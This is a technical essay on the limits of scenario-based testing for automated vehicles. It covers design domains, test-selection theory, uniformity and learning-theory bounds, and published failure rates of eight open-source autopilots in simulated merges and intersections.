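# Why One Passed Test Does Not Vouch for Other Situations, and What This Costs in Verifying Autonomous Systems

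## What is tested and how a test result is used

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in an environment its makers do not control. Driverless taxis are a familiar example, but delivery robots, satellites and software without a body also count. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers and questioned 13 practitioners and researchers for *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, and found a common view that programs managing investments are autonomous systems too. Developers test such a system before release by placing it in a situation, letting it act, and comparing what it did with what it should have done.

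A test result records how a system behaved once. The decision to release the system concerns future situations, nearly all of which will differ from the test in some respect, such as a wetter road, a shorter gap or a cyclist where there was none. Anyone who bases that decision on the test result has to assume that the behaviour carries over to those situations. This is a problem for every product to some degree, but it is worse for autonomous systems, because their surroundings are open-ended and because, as Song and colleagues point out, a system that keeps learning after release may respond differently to the same input.

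### Scenario, design domain and profile

Most of the vocabulary comes from automated driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, the road users and their states, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. Engineers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle.

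The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which a system was designed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires manufacturers to state this domain, including the maximum speed, the type of road, the countries or areas of operation and any weather limits, such as "no snow". Some domains are very narrow. For cars that park themselves, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed at 30 km/h. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) extends the idea to any software, for instance a network designed to carry ten packets a second up to a certain level of interference.

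A design domain defines where the system may operate but does not specify how often each situation occurs there. The operational profile gives those frequencies as a probability distribution over the situations the system will meet in use. Two taxi fleets can share a design domain, say city streets up to 50 km/h in any weather but snow, and have quite different profiles because one works mainly at night around bars. A failure that appears only in the dark would matter far more to that fleet.

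### From a description to a run

Hazard analysts want to describe situations in plain language, but a simulator needs numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) therefore separates three levels of description, which the field still uses. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a car closes on a slower car in the same lane". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at one value, and it is the only kind that can be run.

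For the slower car, the three levels look like this:

| Level | The slower-car example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car closes on a slower car ahead |
| Logical | Ego speed 0 to 40 km/h, lead speed 5 to 20 km/h, gap 10 to 40 m |
| Concrete | Ego car at 30 km/h, lead car at 10 km/h, 20 m between them, by day on a dry road |

The example slightly widens one from RoboticLab's *Scenario Design*, an online teaching text in which the ego speed starts at 20 km/h. The ranges alone do not quite define the family, because they include cases in which the ego car is slower than the lead car and never catches up. Menzel and colleagues let a logical scenario exclude such cases through conditions that link its parameters (here, ego speed above lead speed). A logical scenario can also include a probability distribution for each range, and it then describes a small part of the operational profile.

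*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario plus criteria for passing and failing, so a concrete scenario alone is not a test. "No collision" is the obvious criterion, but RoboticLab also has labels for a car that came too close, braked too hard or never finished the manoeuvre. Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a recorded drive on a real motorway. They pick out the concrete scenarios in the data and, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes, assign each to the logical scenario whose ranges it fits.

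Members of one such family can differ widely in difficulty. In the concrete run above, the ego car is 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) faster than the lead car, so it would close the 20 m gap in 3.6 seconds. If the lead car holds its speed and the ego car brakes at once, the ego car needs a deceleration of at least Δv²/2d to avoid contact, where Δv is the difference in speed and d is the gap. Here that is about 0.8 m/s², which is gentle braking. In another member of the same family, the ego car travels at 40 km/h and the lead car at 5 km/h, with a gap of 10 m. The ego car would close that gap in about one second, and the required deceleration is 4.7 m/s². If the system needs half a second to react, the car uses up almost half the gap before it starts to brake, and the required deceleration rises to 9.2 m/s², roughly the most that ordinary tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. In the first run, the same delay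 raises it only from 0.8 to 0.9 m/s². A system could therefore pass the first run every time and still hit the lead car in the second.

### Why nobody can run them all

The natural response is to test the whole family. If both speeds vary in steps of 1 km/h and the gap in steps of 1 m, there are 41 ego speeds, 16 lead speeds and 31 gaps, which makes 20,336 combinations. Removing those in which the ego car is not the faster one leaves 13,640. A simulator that completes one run per second would need under four hours. On a test track, at five minutes a run, they would take 47 days of continuous testing, which is expensive but not absurd.

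Besides speed and distance, RoboticLab lists road curvature, road friction, the car's sideways offset in its lane, the error in its estimate of its own position, and the delay in its controller. With just ten values for each of these five, there are 1.36 billion combinations, which would take the simulator 43 years. Two more parameters with ten values each, perhaps for rain and the height of the sun, would bring that to about 4,300 years. Each such parameter multiplies the work by ten, so adding three cancels the gain from using a thousand machines.

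All this is still one logical scenario. The European Commission's regulation lists ten things that another vehicle might do near the ego car, then adds pedestrians, cyclists, animals, debris and stray shopping carts. The 1 km/h step is only a convenience. Speed is continuous, so even a single logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, as Menzel and colleagues note. A tester can save a great deal of time by choosing coarser steps, but must then trust that nothing unexpected happens between them.

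The count also depends on somebody having listed the right parameters. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, imagine a courier robot that swerves off the road to avoid a pile-up, expecting grass. The grass is covered by snow, a surface nobody had included in the robot's requirements, and the robot slides towards a crowd of children. Without a parameter for snow, even a grid of a billion test runs would not have included this situation.

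### Simulation, test track and public road

Testers can run the slower-car scenario in three places. One is simulation, where they control every condition, can set the gap between the cars to the centimetre, and can repeat the run as often as they like without endangering anyone. But the tyres, the sensor signals and the driver ahead are all models, and any of them may be wrong in a way that changes the result.

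A track test uses a real car with real brakes. The lead car can follow a script, so the testers still decide what happens, within the limits of their equipment and the weather, and the people at risk are mostly their own staff. But the track has no strangers who double-park, or who wave the car through and then change their minds.

Tests on public roads involve no modelling, but the testers control very little. If they need a car 20 m ahead travelling at 10 km/h, they have to wait for one. That car's driver also becomes part of the test, exposed to a system not yet shown to be safe, usually without being asked for consent.

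The same test can give different results in simulation and on a track. RoboticLab describes a procedure in which engineers give the simulated road users and the hardware on the track the same starting positions, times and speeds. The paths had similar general shapes, but the timing and the smallest distance between the vehicles differed measurably. Even identical simulations can produce different results, because some driving software does not produce the same output each time. A single pass at 30 km/h, 10 km/h and 20 m therefore does not fully establish that the system will pass again at those exact values, let alone at nearby ones.

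### Finding faults and estimating safety

Developers test a system to find and repair faults, while assessors test it to learn how often it will fail in use. Zhao and colleagues take this distinction from software engineering, where the two activities are called debug testing and acceptance testing. The practical difference is in how the test situations are chosen. A developer picks situations where failures seem likely, but an assessor needs situations in the proportions of the operational profile, or at least needs to know those proportions.

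Tests chosen to find failures can give a poor estimate of safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one in every thousand encounters with a slower car is hard, meaning that the speed is high and the gap is short, and that the system fails in 5% of the hard encounters and never in the others. A developer who runs 1,000 hard cases can expect about 50 failures, which are very useful for finding what to repair. But the 5% is useless as an estimate of safety, because the failure rate over all encounters is one in 20,000, a thousand times lower. An assessor who draws 1,000 encounters at random from real traffic has a fair sample, but there is a 95% chance that it contains no failures. The developer would learn nothing from such a sample, and the assessor would learn little, because measuring a rate this low takes far more driving.

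The wrong mix of tests can distort an estimate even when failures are common. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and gets 86%. Both figures are wrong for Germany, where there are about three dogs to every four cats and the program would be right 90.7% of the time. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions. In general, θ = Σ θᵢpᵢ, where θ is the overall failure probability, θᵢ is the failure probability in each group of situations, and pᵢ is that group's share of use. Deliberately chosen tests can therefore be used to estimate the overall failure probability if the shares are known. These can be looked up for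 pets but are much harder to determine for road traffic, a problem that Zhao and colleagues list as open, not least because new roads and roadworks keep changing the shares.

Faults also differ in how much they matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a thousand of these prevents one failure every five years, the same as removing a single bug that causes a failure every five years. A long list of repaired faults is therefore rather weak evidence of safety.

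Chosen tests are not always better than random sampling at finding faults. If 1,000 runs are spread evenly over 100 logical scenarios, the scenario of closing on a slower car gets ten of them. If that scenario makes up a fifth of all the situations met in use, a random sample of the same size would contain about 200 such runs and would probably expose a fault there sooner. Zhao and colleagues show with a simple model that neither method is better in general. The better choice depends on where the fault lies and how often traffic leads there.

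Regulators ask for evidence of both kinds. According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the EU rules require a manufacturer to show that the system does not raise risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The approval authority then samples this evidence, tests selected functions on a track and observes the vehicle in real traffic. The first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also call for simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They put comparatively little weight on any single pass or fail. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring after release, and on the safety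 case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. A passed test is one piece of evidence in that argument, and the manufacturer still has to give a reason why it should count for situations that nobody tested.

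## When one test can speak for other situations

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have been proving theorems that extend the result of a passed test to untested situations. Each theorem requires an assumption about the system under test that tests alone cannot establish. A simple argument shows why this assumption is necessary.

### Two cars with identical results

Suppose a car has passed all 13,640 runs on the grid for closing on a slower car. A second car has the same software plus one extra line, which makes it accelerate only in one situation between the grid points, say at an ego speed of 33.5 km/h, a lead speed of 12 km/h and a gap of 17 m. The second car would pass the same runs and produce the same recordings, so an assessor who has only the recordings cannot tell the two cars apart. The same argument applies to any finite set of tests that leaves something out, however large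 or well chosen the set is. It applies to black-box testing, in which the tester sees only what goes into the system and what comes out.

There is good reason to dismiss the second car on the grounds that nobody would write the extra line, but that reason comes from knowing how people write software, not from the 13,640 runs. Faults of this shape can also arise by accident. Bernot's *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* describes a small program that keeps a pile of numbers. Users can add a number, remove the top one or read it. The program also counts the additions since the last removal, and when that count is exactly one, it reports the height of the pile instead of the top number. A tester might check a pile by reading its height and then reading and removing the numbers one at a time. This never exposes the fault, because every removal resets the count to zero. But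 a user who removes a number, adds another and reads it will get the height of the pile.

Gaudel and Le Gall (2008) point out in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications* that passing every possible test once proves a system correct only if the system is deterministic, so that no hidden internal state affects the results. Driving software that gives different results in identical simulations does not meet this condition. They add that all testing methods make assumptions, since an erratic or "diabolic" system may pass a set of tests and fail later.

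One failed test, by contrast, is enough on its own to prove a system incorrect. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey by Zhu, Hall and May, opens with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 statement that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove there are none.

### Ideal tests

Three years after Dijkstra's remark, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, which appears to contradict it. Bougé (1985) restates their definitions in logical notation in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*.

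Let D be the set of all situations the system can meet, and let OK(x) mean that the system behaves correctly in situation x. A test is a set T of situations from D, and it succeeds if OK(x) holds for every x in T. A criterion C is a rule that accepts some of these sets as adequate tests and rejects the rest. "Include at least one run on a wet road" would be a criterion. Two properties matter:

- C is *reliable* if all the tests it accepts agree, so that either all of them succeed or all of them fail.
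- C is *valid* if, whenever OK(x) is false for some x in D, C accepts at least one test that fails.

An ideal criterion has both properties, and an ideal test is one that such a criterion accepts. The fundamental theorem is that a system which passes one ideal test behaves correctly in every situation in D. The proof is by contradiction. If the system were wrong somewhere in D, C would accept some test that the system fails, because C is valid. The system would then fail every test C accepts, because C is reliable and all accepted tests agree. This contradicts the fact that the system passed one of them.

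This does not conflict with the argument about the two cars. The second car passes the 13,640 runs and still has an error, so no criterion that accepts those runs as an adequate test is ideal for it. An assessor therefore has to know already that the first car is not the second one before applying the theorem to it.

Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that the practical value of their theorem depends on being able to show that a test is reliable. They gave examples in which running every statement or every path of a program is not enough to make a test reliable. In a similar, simple case, a program should brake whenever the gap is below 20 m, but the programmer typed 15. Tests at 10 m and 30 m run both branches and give the right results, but the car does not brake at 17 m.

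### No recipe for every program

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no procedure a computer could carry out produces an ideal test for every program. He called a set of test data reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program contains one, so his term covers both of the properties above.

A standard argument from the theory of computation shows why. For any program M, we can write another program P that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has finished by then and 0 otherwise. Suppose the specification requires 0 for every n. Then P is correct if and only if M never finishes. A procedure of the kind Howden ruled out would give a finite list of numbers on which to test P, and we could use the results to determine whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every M.

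Howden's result concerns a recipe for all programs, so one may still exist for some narrower class. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, found a different weakness, in the definitions themselves. As Zhu and colleagues report, they showed that reliability and validity are not independent, because for any given program every criterion has at least one of the two. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error but passes every test the criterion accepts. Those tests all give the same result, so the criterion is reliable.

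In the slower-car example, a criterion that is only reliable or only valid can miss the error. The car needs half a second to react and hits the lead car in the hardest runs. A criterion that accepts any single run with a gap of at least 30 m is reliable because all such runs succeed, but for the same reason it can't expose the error. A criterion that accepts any single run from the whole family is valid because some of those runs fail, but a tester who picks an easy one will see a pass.

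Together, the definitions are nearly circular. If a system has no errors, every criterion is ideal for it, even one that accepts an empty test. If it has an error, an ideal criterion accepts only tests that the system fails. So once a system has passed a test that the criterion accepts, the criterion is ideal if and only if the system is correct, which is what the assessor wanted to find out.

Repairs add to the problem because a criterion that was ideal before a repair may not be ideal after it. Suppose the car fails the hardest run in the family. A criterion that accepts only this run is ideal for the current version of the car. The developers then shorten the reaction time, and the car passes. For the new version, the criterion is ideal only if no other error remains, so the assessor can't infer that it is still ideal from its status before the repair.

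### Groups that pass or fail together

Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing the situations into groups called revealing subdomains. Within each group, the system either behaves correctly every time or fails every time. Bougé calls such a group uniform, meaning that if OK(x) holds for one x in the group, it holds for all of them. A tester who has divided D into uniform groups needs only one test from each, and if all of these tests pass, the system is correct throughout D.

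The uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that a particular group has this property. Bougé explains that some such hypothesis is unavoidable, because a finite number of results has to support a conclusion about infinitely many situations, and only an assumption that itself covers infinitely many situations can fill the gap.

Bernot builds a theory of test selection on this idea. He asks a tester to supply hypotheses about the program along with the tests, such that

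hypotheses + success of the tests ⇔ correctness.

Stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests. A tester who assumes almost nothing has to run every case, while one who assumes that the program is correct can satisfy the formula without running any. Practical testing lies between these extremes, and a tester who uses the formula has to state how much they are assuming.

His main example is a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. Lists can be any length, so he limits them with a regularity hypothesis, the assumption that a program correct for all lists up to a certain size is correct for all lists. With short lists, there are at most four numbers to choose, but still infinitely many ways to choose them. However, four different numbers can be arranged in only 24 orders, and the program's behavior should depend only on their order. Applying a uniformity hypothesis to each order reduces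 the infinite set of choices to 24.

Both hypotheses can be false. If the program stores its list in an array with 100 places, it may handle every shorter list correctly and fail on the 101st number. Gaudel and Le Gall warn about this and advise testers to choose the size limit with some knowledge of the program's internals, including array bounds. Bernot concedes that both hypotheses are strong and may seem unreasonable. He defends them because testers rely on them anyway, usually without saying so, and because testing aims to find counterexamples rather than to prove correctness. This is a fair defence of the method as a way of finding faults, but it is less helpful to an assessor who has to decide whether a car may go on the road, because the assessor needs the hypotheses to be true.

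The car with the half-second delay shows that uniformity over the whole family is false for the slower-car scenario. Even the full grid of 13,640 runs rests on the uniformity hypothesis that each run can stand for all the speeds and gaps that round to it. A tester who wants fewer runs could group them by how hard the car has to brake. With a reaction time of t, the deceleration needed is Δv²/(2(d − tΔv)), where Δv is the difference in speed and d is the gap. One group might contain all runs that need between 1 and 2 m/s². Any working brakes can achieve that, so if the reaction time is always the same, one run from this group can stand for the rest.

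Here are two members of the group, both of which need about 1.3 m/s² with a reaction time of half a second:

| | Ego speed | Lead speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 26 km/h | 10 km/h | 10 m |
| Run B | 40 km/h | 5 km/h | 40 m |

Suppose the camera software recognises a slow car only within 10 m. This makes no difference in run A. In run B, the ego car covers the first 30 m of the gap without detecting the slow car, and then must brake at 9.2 m/s², about the limit of its tyres. Grouping the two runs together was right for the brakes but not for the camera, so a tester who ran only A would have passed a car that is likely to crash in B.

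The tester could split the group by distance, and then by light and by the colour of the lead car. Each split makes the hypothesis more believable but multiplies the number of tests, and after enough splits the tester again faces the billions of combinations that the groups were meant to avoid. For the insertion program, the specification shows where to split, because it treats a larger number differently from a smaller one. No comparable document lists the features of a street scene that matter for a camera. Researchers have also measured driving software that passes one scenario and fails a close neighbour, so the hypothesis can fail in practice. An engineer who can prove a limit on how fast the outcome changes with speed and gap can extend a test's result to nearby situations without forming groups, but that limit is also a premise about the system.

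### Learned components

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tried to extend the uniformity hypothesis to machine learning. They start from common practice in the car industry, where testers of a braking system might divide speed into the ranges 0 to 5, 5 to 30, 30 to 80 and 80 to 200 km/h. Under the usual uniformity hypothesis, a test at 35 km/h has the same outcome as one at 72 km/h because both speeds are in the same range. That is probably reasonable if the pass criterion is only that the brakes engage, but not if the car has to stop within 20 m, because braking at 8 m/s² it needs about 6 m from 35 km/h and 25 m from 72 km/h.

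For learned components, they consider it too demanding to require the same outcome across even a well-chosen range. A network that recognises pedestrians will miss some of them, and no one can state a rule for which ones, so its results within a group will be mixed. They therefore require only that every situation in a group have the same probability of failure, which makes each test like a toss of the same biased coin. Testers should keep splitting the groups until they expect this to hold.

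The new hypothesis is easier to believe, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. A single pass no longer settles the whole group, because a component with a failure probability of 5% still passes any given test 95% of the time. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a developer's claim of 5%, give or take a tenth of that figure, takes at least 9,326 tests, of which at most 513 may fail. The calculation covers one group, with settings that allow a wrong verdict one time in five. They acknowledge that the same procedure for a whole design domain would take far too many tests, and suggest generating test images artificially and concentrating the tests on the groups where they add most to the precision of the estimate.

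The argument about the two cars applies here too. Suppose 5% of the images in a group show night scenes. One network fails on every night image and no others, while a second fails on each image with a probability of 5%, whatever the light. Only the second satisfies the hypothesis. If a tester draws 9,326 images at random, each network is expected to fail about 466 times, so the totals don't show which network is which. The tester can discover the difference by sorting the failures by light, but must first suspect that light matters.

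They also ran an experiment with a network that classifies pictures of pedestrians, whose accuracy on the training data was about 95.5%. When they chose test images evenly across the groups, they measured a clearly different accuracy. When they chose images in estimated real-world proportions and accounted for links between attributes, the result was close to 95.5%. This is decent evidence for weighting groups by how often they occur, but it doesn't test the hypothesis itself, because an average can be accurate even if the failure probability varies a great deal within each group.

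### Limiting which systems are possible

The second car at the start of this section was a problem because nothing ruled it out. If the assessor had a complete list of the systems that might be on the track, and the list did not include the car with the extra line, the argument would fail.

*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proves that if two programs both belong to a known finite set S, a finite number of test points is enough to establish that they are equivalent. Suppose one of the programs is a correct reference. For each program in S that behaves differently from the reference, a tester can choose one input on which the two differ. This takes at most |S| − 1 inputs, where |S| is the number of programs in S, and any program in S that agrees with the reference on all of them must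 be equivalent to it. The report also proves that the expected number of points is at most the logarithm of |S|.

Chow narrowed the problem another way in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*. Because the general problem has no solution, he considered only control structures that behave like finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states and move between them by fixed rules. Gaudel and Le Gall explain that methods of this type assume the real system has no more states than its specification. This limits the faults that could stay hidden. For example, a fault that appears only on the thousandth use requires the system to count to a thousand, which takes about a thousand states. A traffic light controller may well satisfy the assumption, but hardly anyone could confirm it for a car that steers by camera.

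Learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples a machine needs in order to learn a pattern, provides a similar result for random tests. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, apply this bound to software:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of tests, which the tester draws independently from one fixed probability distribution over situations.
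- H is a finite set of hypotheses, each of which predicts the result in every situation. |H| is their number, and one of them has to be true.
- ε is the tolerated error, that is, the probability that a hypothesis predicts wrongly in a new situation from the same distribution.
- δ is the tolerated risk that the sample is unrepresentative and the guarantee does not hold.

With m or more tests, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis that fits all the results has an error of at most ε. A hypothesis with an error above ε fits one random test with a probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all m tests is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

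Walkinshaw and colleagues work through a program that takes three side lengths and reports what type of triangle they form. They consider only which parts of the code the tests will run, not whether the answers are right. The code has 16 blocks, and each block runs in all tests, some or none, so there are 3^16 = 43,046,721 hypotheses. The natural logarithm of that number is 17.58. With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is (17.58 + 2.30)/0.1 = 198.8, so 199 tests are enough. After three random tests, the only mistake left was the prediction that the block for equilateral triangles would never run, and it remained until test 112.

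That was partly luck. With side lengths from 1 to 10, one random triple in 100 is equilateral, and the 199 tests had a 13.5% chance of including none. With lengths from 1 to 100, one triple in 10,000 is equilateral, and 199 tests would include none 98% of the time. The bound is 199 tests in both cases. The theorem still holds, because it limits only the average error over the distribution, and a hypothesis that is wrong once in 10,000 cases has an average error far below 0.1.

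For a car, the rare cases are often the fatal ones. If one encounter in a thousand with a slower car is hard, a car that crashes in every hard encounter and no others has a failure rate of 0.1%. Guarantees with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 both permit that rate. To rule out such a car, the tester would need to know the share of hard encounters and use an ε smaller than that share. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests, so it lapses when the operational profile changes. Testers also may not use early results to choose later tests, which a developer looking for faults would want to do.

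The other obstacle is H, the set of hypotheses. An assessor who wants only the average failure rate of a car that has passed every random test needs just one hypothesis, "it never fails", so ln|H| is zero. An assessor who wants to know in which situations the car fails needs the full set, and its size depends entirely on what the assessor is prepared to assume. If any combination of passes and failures is possible across the 13,640 runs, |H| is 2^13,640, and with ε = δ = 0.1 the bound is about 94,600 tests, nearly seven times the number of runs on the grid. If the car instead passes every run up to some level of required braking and fails every run above it, there are at most 13,641 hypotheses, one for each possible cut-off, and the bound falls to 119. The lower bound depends on assuming such a cut-off, and that assumption is false for the car whose camera does not recognise distant vehicles.

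Walkinshaw and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general method for working out the size of H for real software, so they predict only code coverage, for which counting the statements is enough. They tried this on a driving system called TCP in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with 2,400 simulated drives and ε = 0.2. For each of 32 program files, a random sample of the size given by the bound produced coverage within one percentage point of the coverage from all 2,400 drives.

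So the bound predicted quite well when further drives would stop reaching new code. But by then the drives had run only 9% to 64% of the statements, depending on the file. In other_leading_vehicle.py, the figure was 11%, and more drives from the same source would hardly have raised it. Some of the remaining code may not have been needed in these drives, but one cannot tell from the coverage figures. Coverage is even less informative for a neural network, which typically executes the same statements for every image, whether or not it recognises the car ahead.

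## Evidence that automated driving systems do not meet the conditions

Every theorem that extends a passed test to other situations needs a premise about the system. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked whether eight openly available autopilots satisfy two such premises. Testers rely on both, mostly without saying so, but most of the autopilots satisfied neither.

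*Rationality* means that a system which passes a hard test also passes the easier ones. An engineer who tests a new bridge with only the heaviest lorry makes the same assumption. *Determinacy* means that a system which passes a manoeuvre also passes when the test starts partway through it. If a car brakes safely from 70 km/h and has slowed to 50 km/h after 20 m, the tester need not run another test that starts at that point at 50 km/h. Like the uniformity hypothesis, both assumptions let testers infer many results from one. They are specific enough that a single pair of runs can refute either one.

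### What makes one test harder than another

The definition of "harder" can't depend on which tests the system fails, or rationality would be true by definition. Li and colleagues define it by what a car could do. A policy, in their terms, is the full sequence of positions and speeds with which the ego car responds to a test, and it is safe if it avoids collisions and obeys the traffic rules. For two tests A and B with the same road layout and the same starting state of the ego car, A is at least as hard as B if

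safe policies for A ⊆ safe policies for B.

When the ego car approaches a stationary car at 10 m/s, every way of stopping within 20 m is also a way of stopping within 30 m. Some ways of stopping within 30 m take more than 20 m, so the 20 m test is harder. Some pairs of tests can't be ranked this way. If one test has less room in front and the other has less room behind, each may allow a policy that the other rules out.

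A system that passes the harder test has used a policy that would also have been safe in the easier one, but it may not use that policy there. With more room, it may attempt something more ambitious and crash. Rationality is the assumption that this does not happen.

### The hardest merge a car can manage

In the main example, the car being tested (the ego car) is on a side road that joins a main road at a yield sign. A second car is approaching on the main road and has priority, and a third is in the same lane as the second, just beyond the merge point. The ego car can wait for the second car, or it can go first and then avoid hitting the third. The other two cars have no duty to react to the ego car, so a tester can fix their movements in advance.

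The test is hardest when the arriving car drives at the speed limit throughout and the car ahead stands still. A policy that is safe against these two is also safe if the arriving car is slower or the car ahead moves off. This leaves four numbers: the ego car's distance from the merge point x_e, its speed v_e, and the distances x_a and x_f of the arriving car and the car ahead from the same point. The ego car's own abilities come in through three functions:

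- B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v.
- T(x, v) is the time it needs to cover distance x when it accelerates from speed v.
- V(x, v) is the speed it has reached by then.

Waiting is safe as long as B(v_e) ≤ x_e. To go first, the ego car must reach the merge point before the arriving car, which travels at the speed limit v_L, and must then be able to stop behind the car ahead:

T(x_e, v_e) ≤ x_a / v_L and B(V(x_e, v_e)) ≤ x_f.

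The hardest feasible test turns both conditions into equalities, so x_a = v_L · T(x_e, v_e) and x_f = B(V(x_e, v_e)).

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) gives values of these functions for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. When the ego car is 40 m before the merge point at 10 m/s, and the speed limit on the main road is 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), Apollo needs 17.3 m to stop, so it can still wait. If it accelerates, it reaches the merge point in 3.2 seconds, while the arriving car covers 71 m. By then Apollo is going 15 m/s and needs 31.7 m to stop. So in the hardest merge it can manage, the arriving car is 71 m before the merge point and the stationary car is 31.7 m beyond it.

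The calculation also shows which tests are too easy to be informative. At a constant 10 m/s, the ego car would reach the merge point in four seconds, and the arriving car would cover 89 m in that time. If the arriving car starts more than 89 m from the merge point, the ego car gets there first even if it ignores the other car. Below 71 m, the ego car cannot go first, so a test that required it to do so would penalise it unfairly.

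The 71 m is a tight limit, because both cars reach the merge point at the same moment, one at 15 m/s and the other at 22 m/s. The 2024 report by Li and colleagues also includes room for the arriving car to stop, which adds 59.5 m and raises the two limits to about 131 m and 148 m. This seems more sensible for a merge, because both cars end up in one lane. The order of difficulty is the same under both formulas. If the other conditions stay fixed, 80 m is harder than 90 m, so a system that merges safely at 80 m and crashes at 90 m is not rational.

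### From four million tests to fifty

Testing 50 starting distances for the ego car, 20 speeds, and 64 distances for each of the other two cars (steps of 5 m up to 320 m) would take 4,096,000 tests. If the system is rational, the hardest feasible merge from each combination of starting distance and speed can stand for all the easier ones, which leaves 1,000 tests. If it is also determinate, a run from the longest starting distance passes through the later states, so the tester needs only 20 tests, one for each speed.

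The tester can also use fewer speeds, provided that starting faster never shortens the stopping distance or delays the arrival. Five speeds might then be enough. Since nobody knows the three functions exactly, a careful tester would run perhaps ten tests around each calculated limit, including some on the side where the car should wait, for a total of 50 runs.

The last step leaves a gap. With Apollo's figures and a start 40 m from the merge point, if the ego car starts at 10 m/s, the arriving car has to be at least 71 m away and the stationary car at least 31.7 m beyond the merge point. If it starts at 15 m/s, these distances are 53 m and about 44 m. For speeds in between, the tester can infer a pass only if the arriving car is at least 71 m away and the stationary car is at least about 44 m beyond the merge point. A start at 14 m/s with the arriving car at 60 m should be manageable but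 is not covered. Smaller speed steps reduce the gap, and Li and colleagues show how to calculate its size.

### What the eight autopilots did

Four of the autopilots are modular, meaning that separate programs handle tasks such as planning and control. These are Apollo, Autoware, and the built-in drivers of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, are end-to-end systems, in which a learned model drives using sensor data. Li and colleagues tested all eight in simulated merges, lane changes, and intersections with yield signs or traffic lights.

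The table shows two kinds of failure, each as a share of the tests in a scenario type. Some failures occurred at the boundary where the autopilot switches from waiting to going. Others occurred on easier tests after the autopilot had passed a harder one.

| Autopilot | Failures at the boundary | Failures on easier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | 0.8% to 55.4%, in all four types | 3.9%, lane change |
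| Autoware (modular) | 16.7% to 61.2%, in three types | none reported |
| CARLA (modular) | 9.0% to 47.5%, in three types | none reported |
| LGSVL (modular) | 10.5% to 58.1%, in three types | none reported |
| InterFuser (learned) | 5.1% to 65.5%, in all four types | 1.7%, merge; 3.8%, lane change |
| MILE (learned) | 9.5% to 60.3%, in three types | 7.3%, traffic lights |
| Transfuser (learned) | 6.8% to 71.5%, in two types | 4.2%, merge |
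| LMDrive (learned) | 2.5%, merge only | 4.9%, merge |

The highest failure rates all come from intersections with yield signs, where a run can fail without a crash if two cars are in the crossing zone at once or the ego car stops inside it. Apollo failed 55.4% of these tests, yet the detailed 2024 results list no collision among them. The choice of tests also raises the rates. For the modular systems, Li and colleagues varied the distances in steps of 40 m and then used finer steps wherever an autopilot switched from waiting to going, which concentrates the tests where autopilots fail most.

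The table omits cases where an autopilot failed from a given starting state regardless of the distances. Autoware never changed lanes in the tests. Its formula for a safe gap required the arriving car to be 313 m away, even if the ego car first came to a stop. Counting only collisions would have shown no failures in Autoware's lane-change tests. LGSVL broke the rules at traffic lights from all four starting states.

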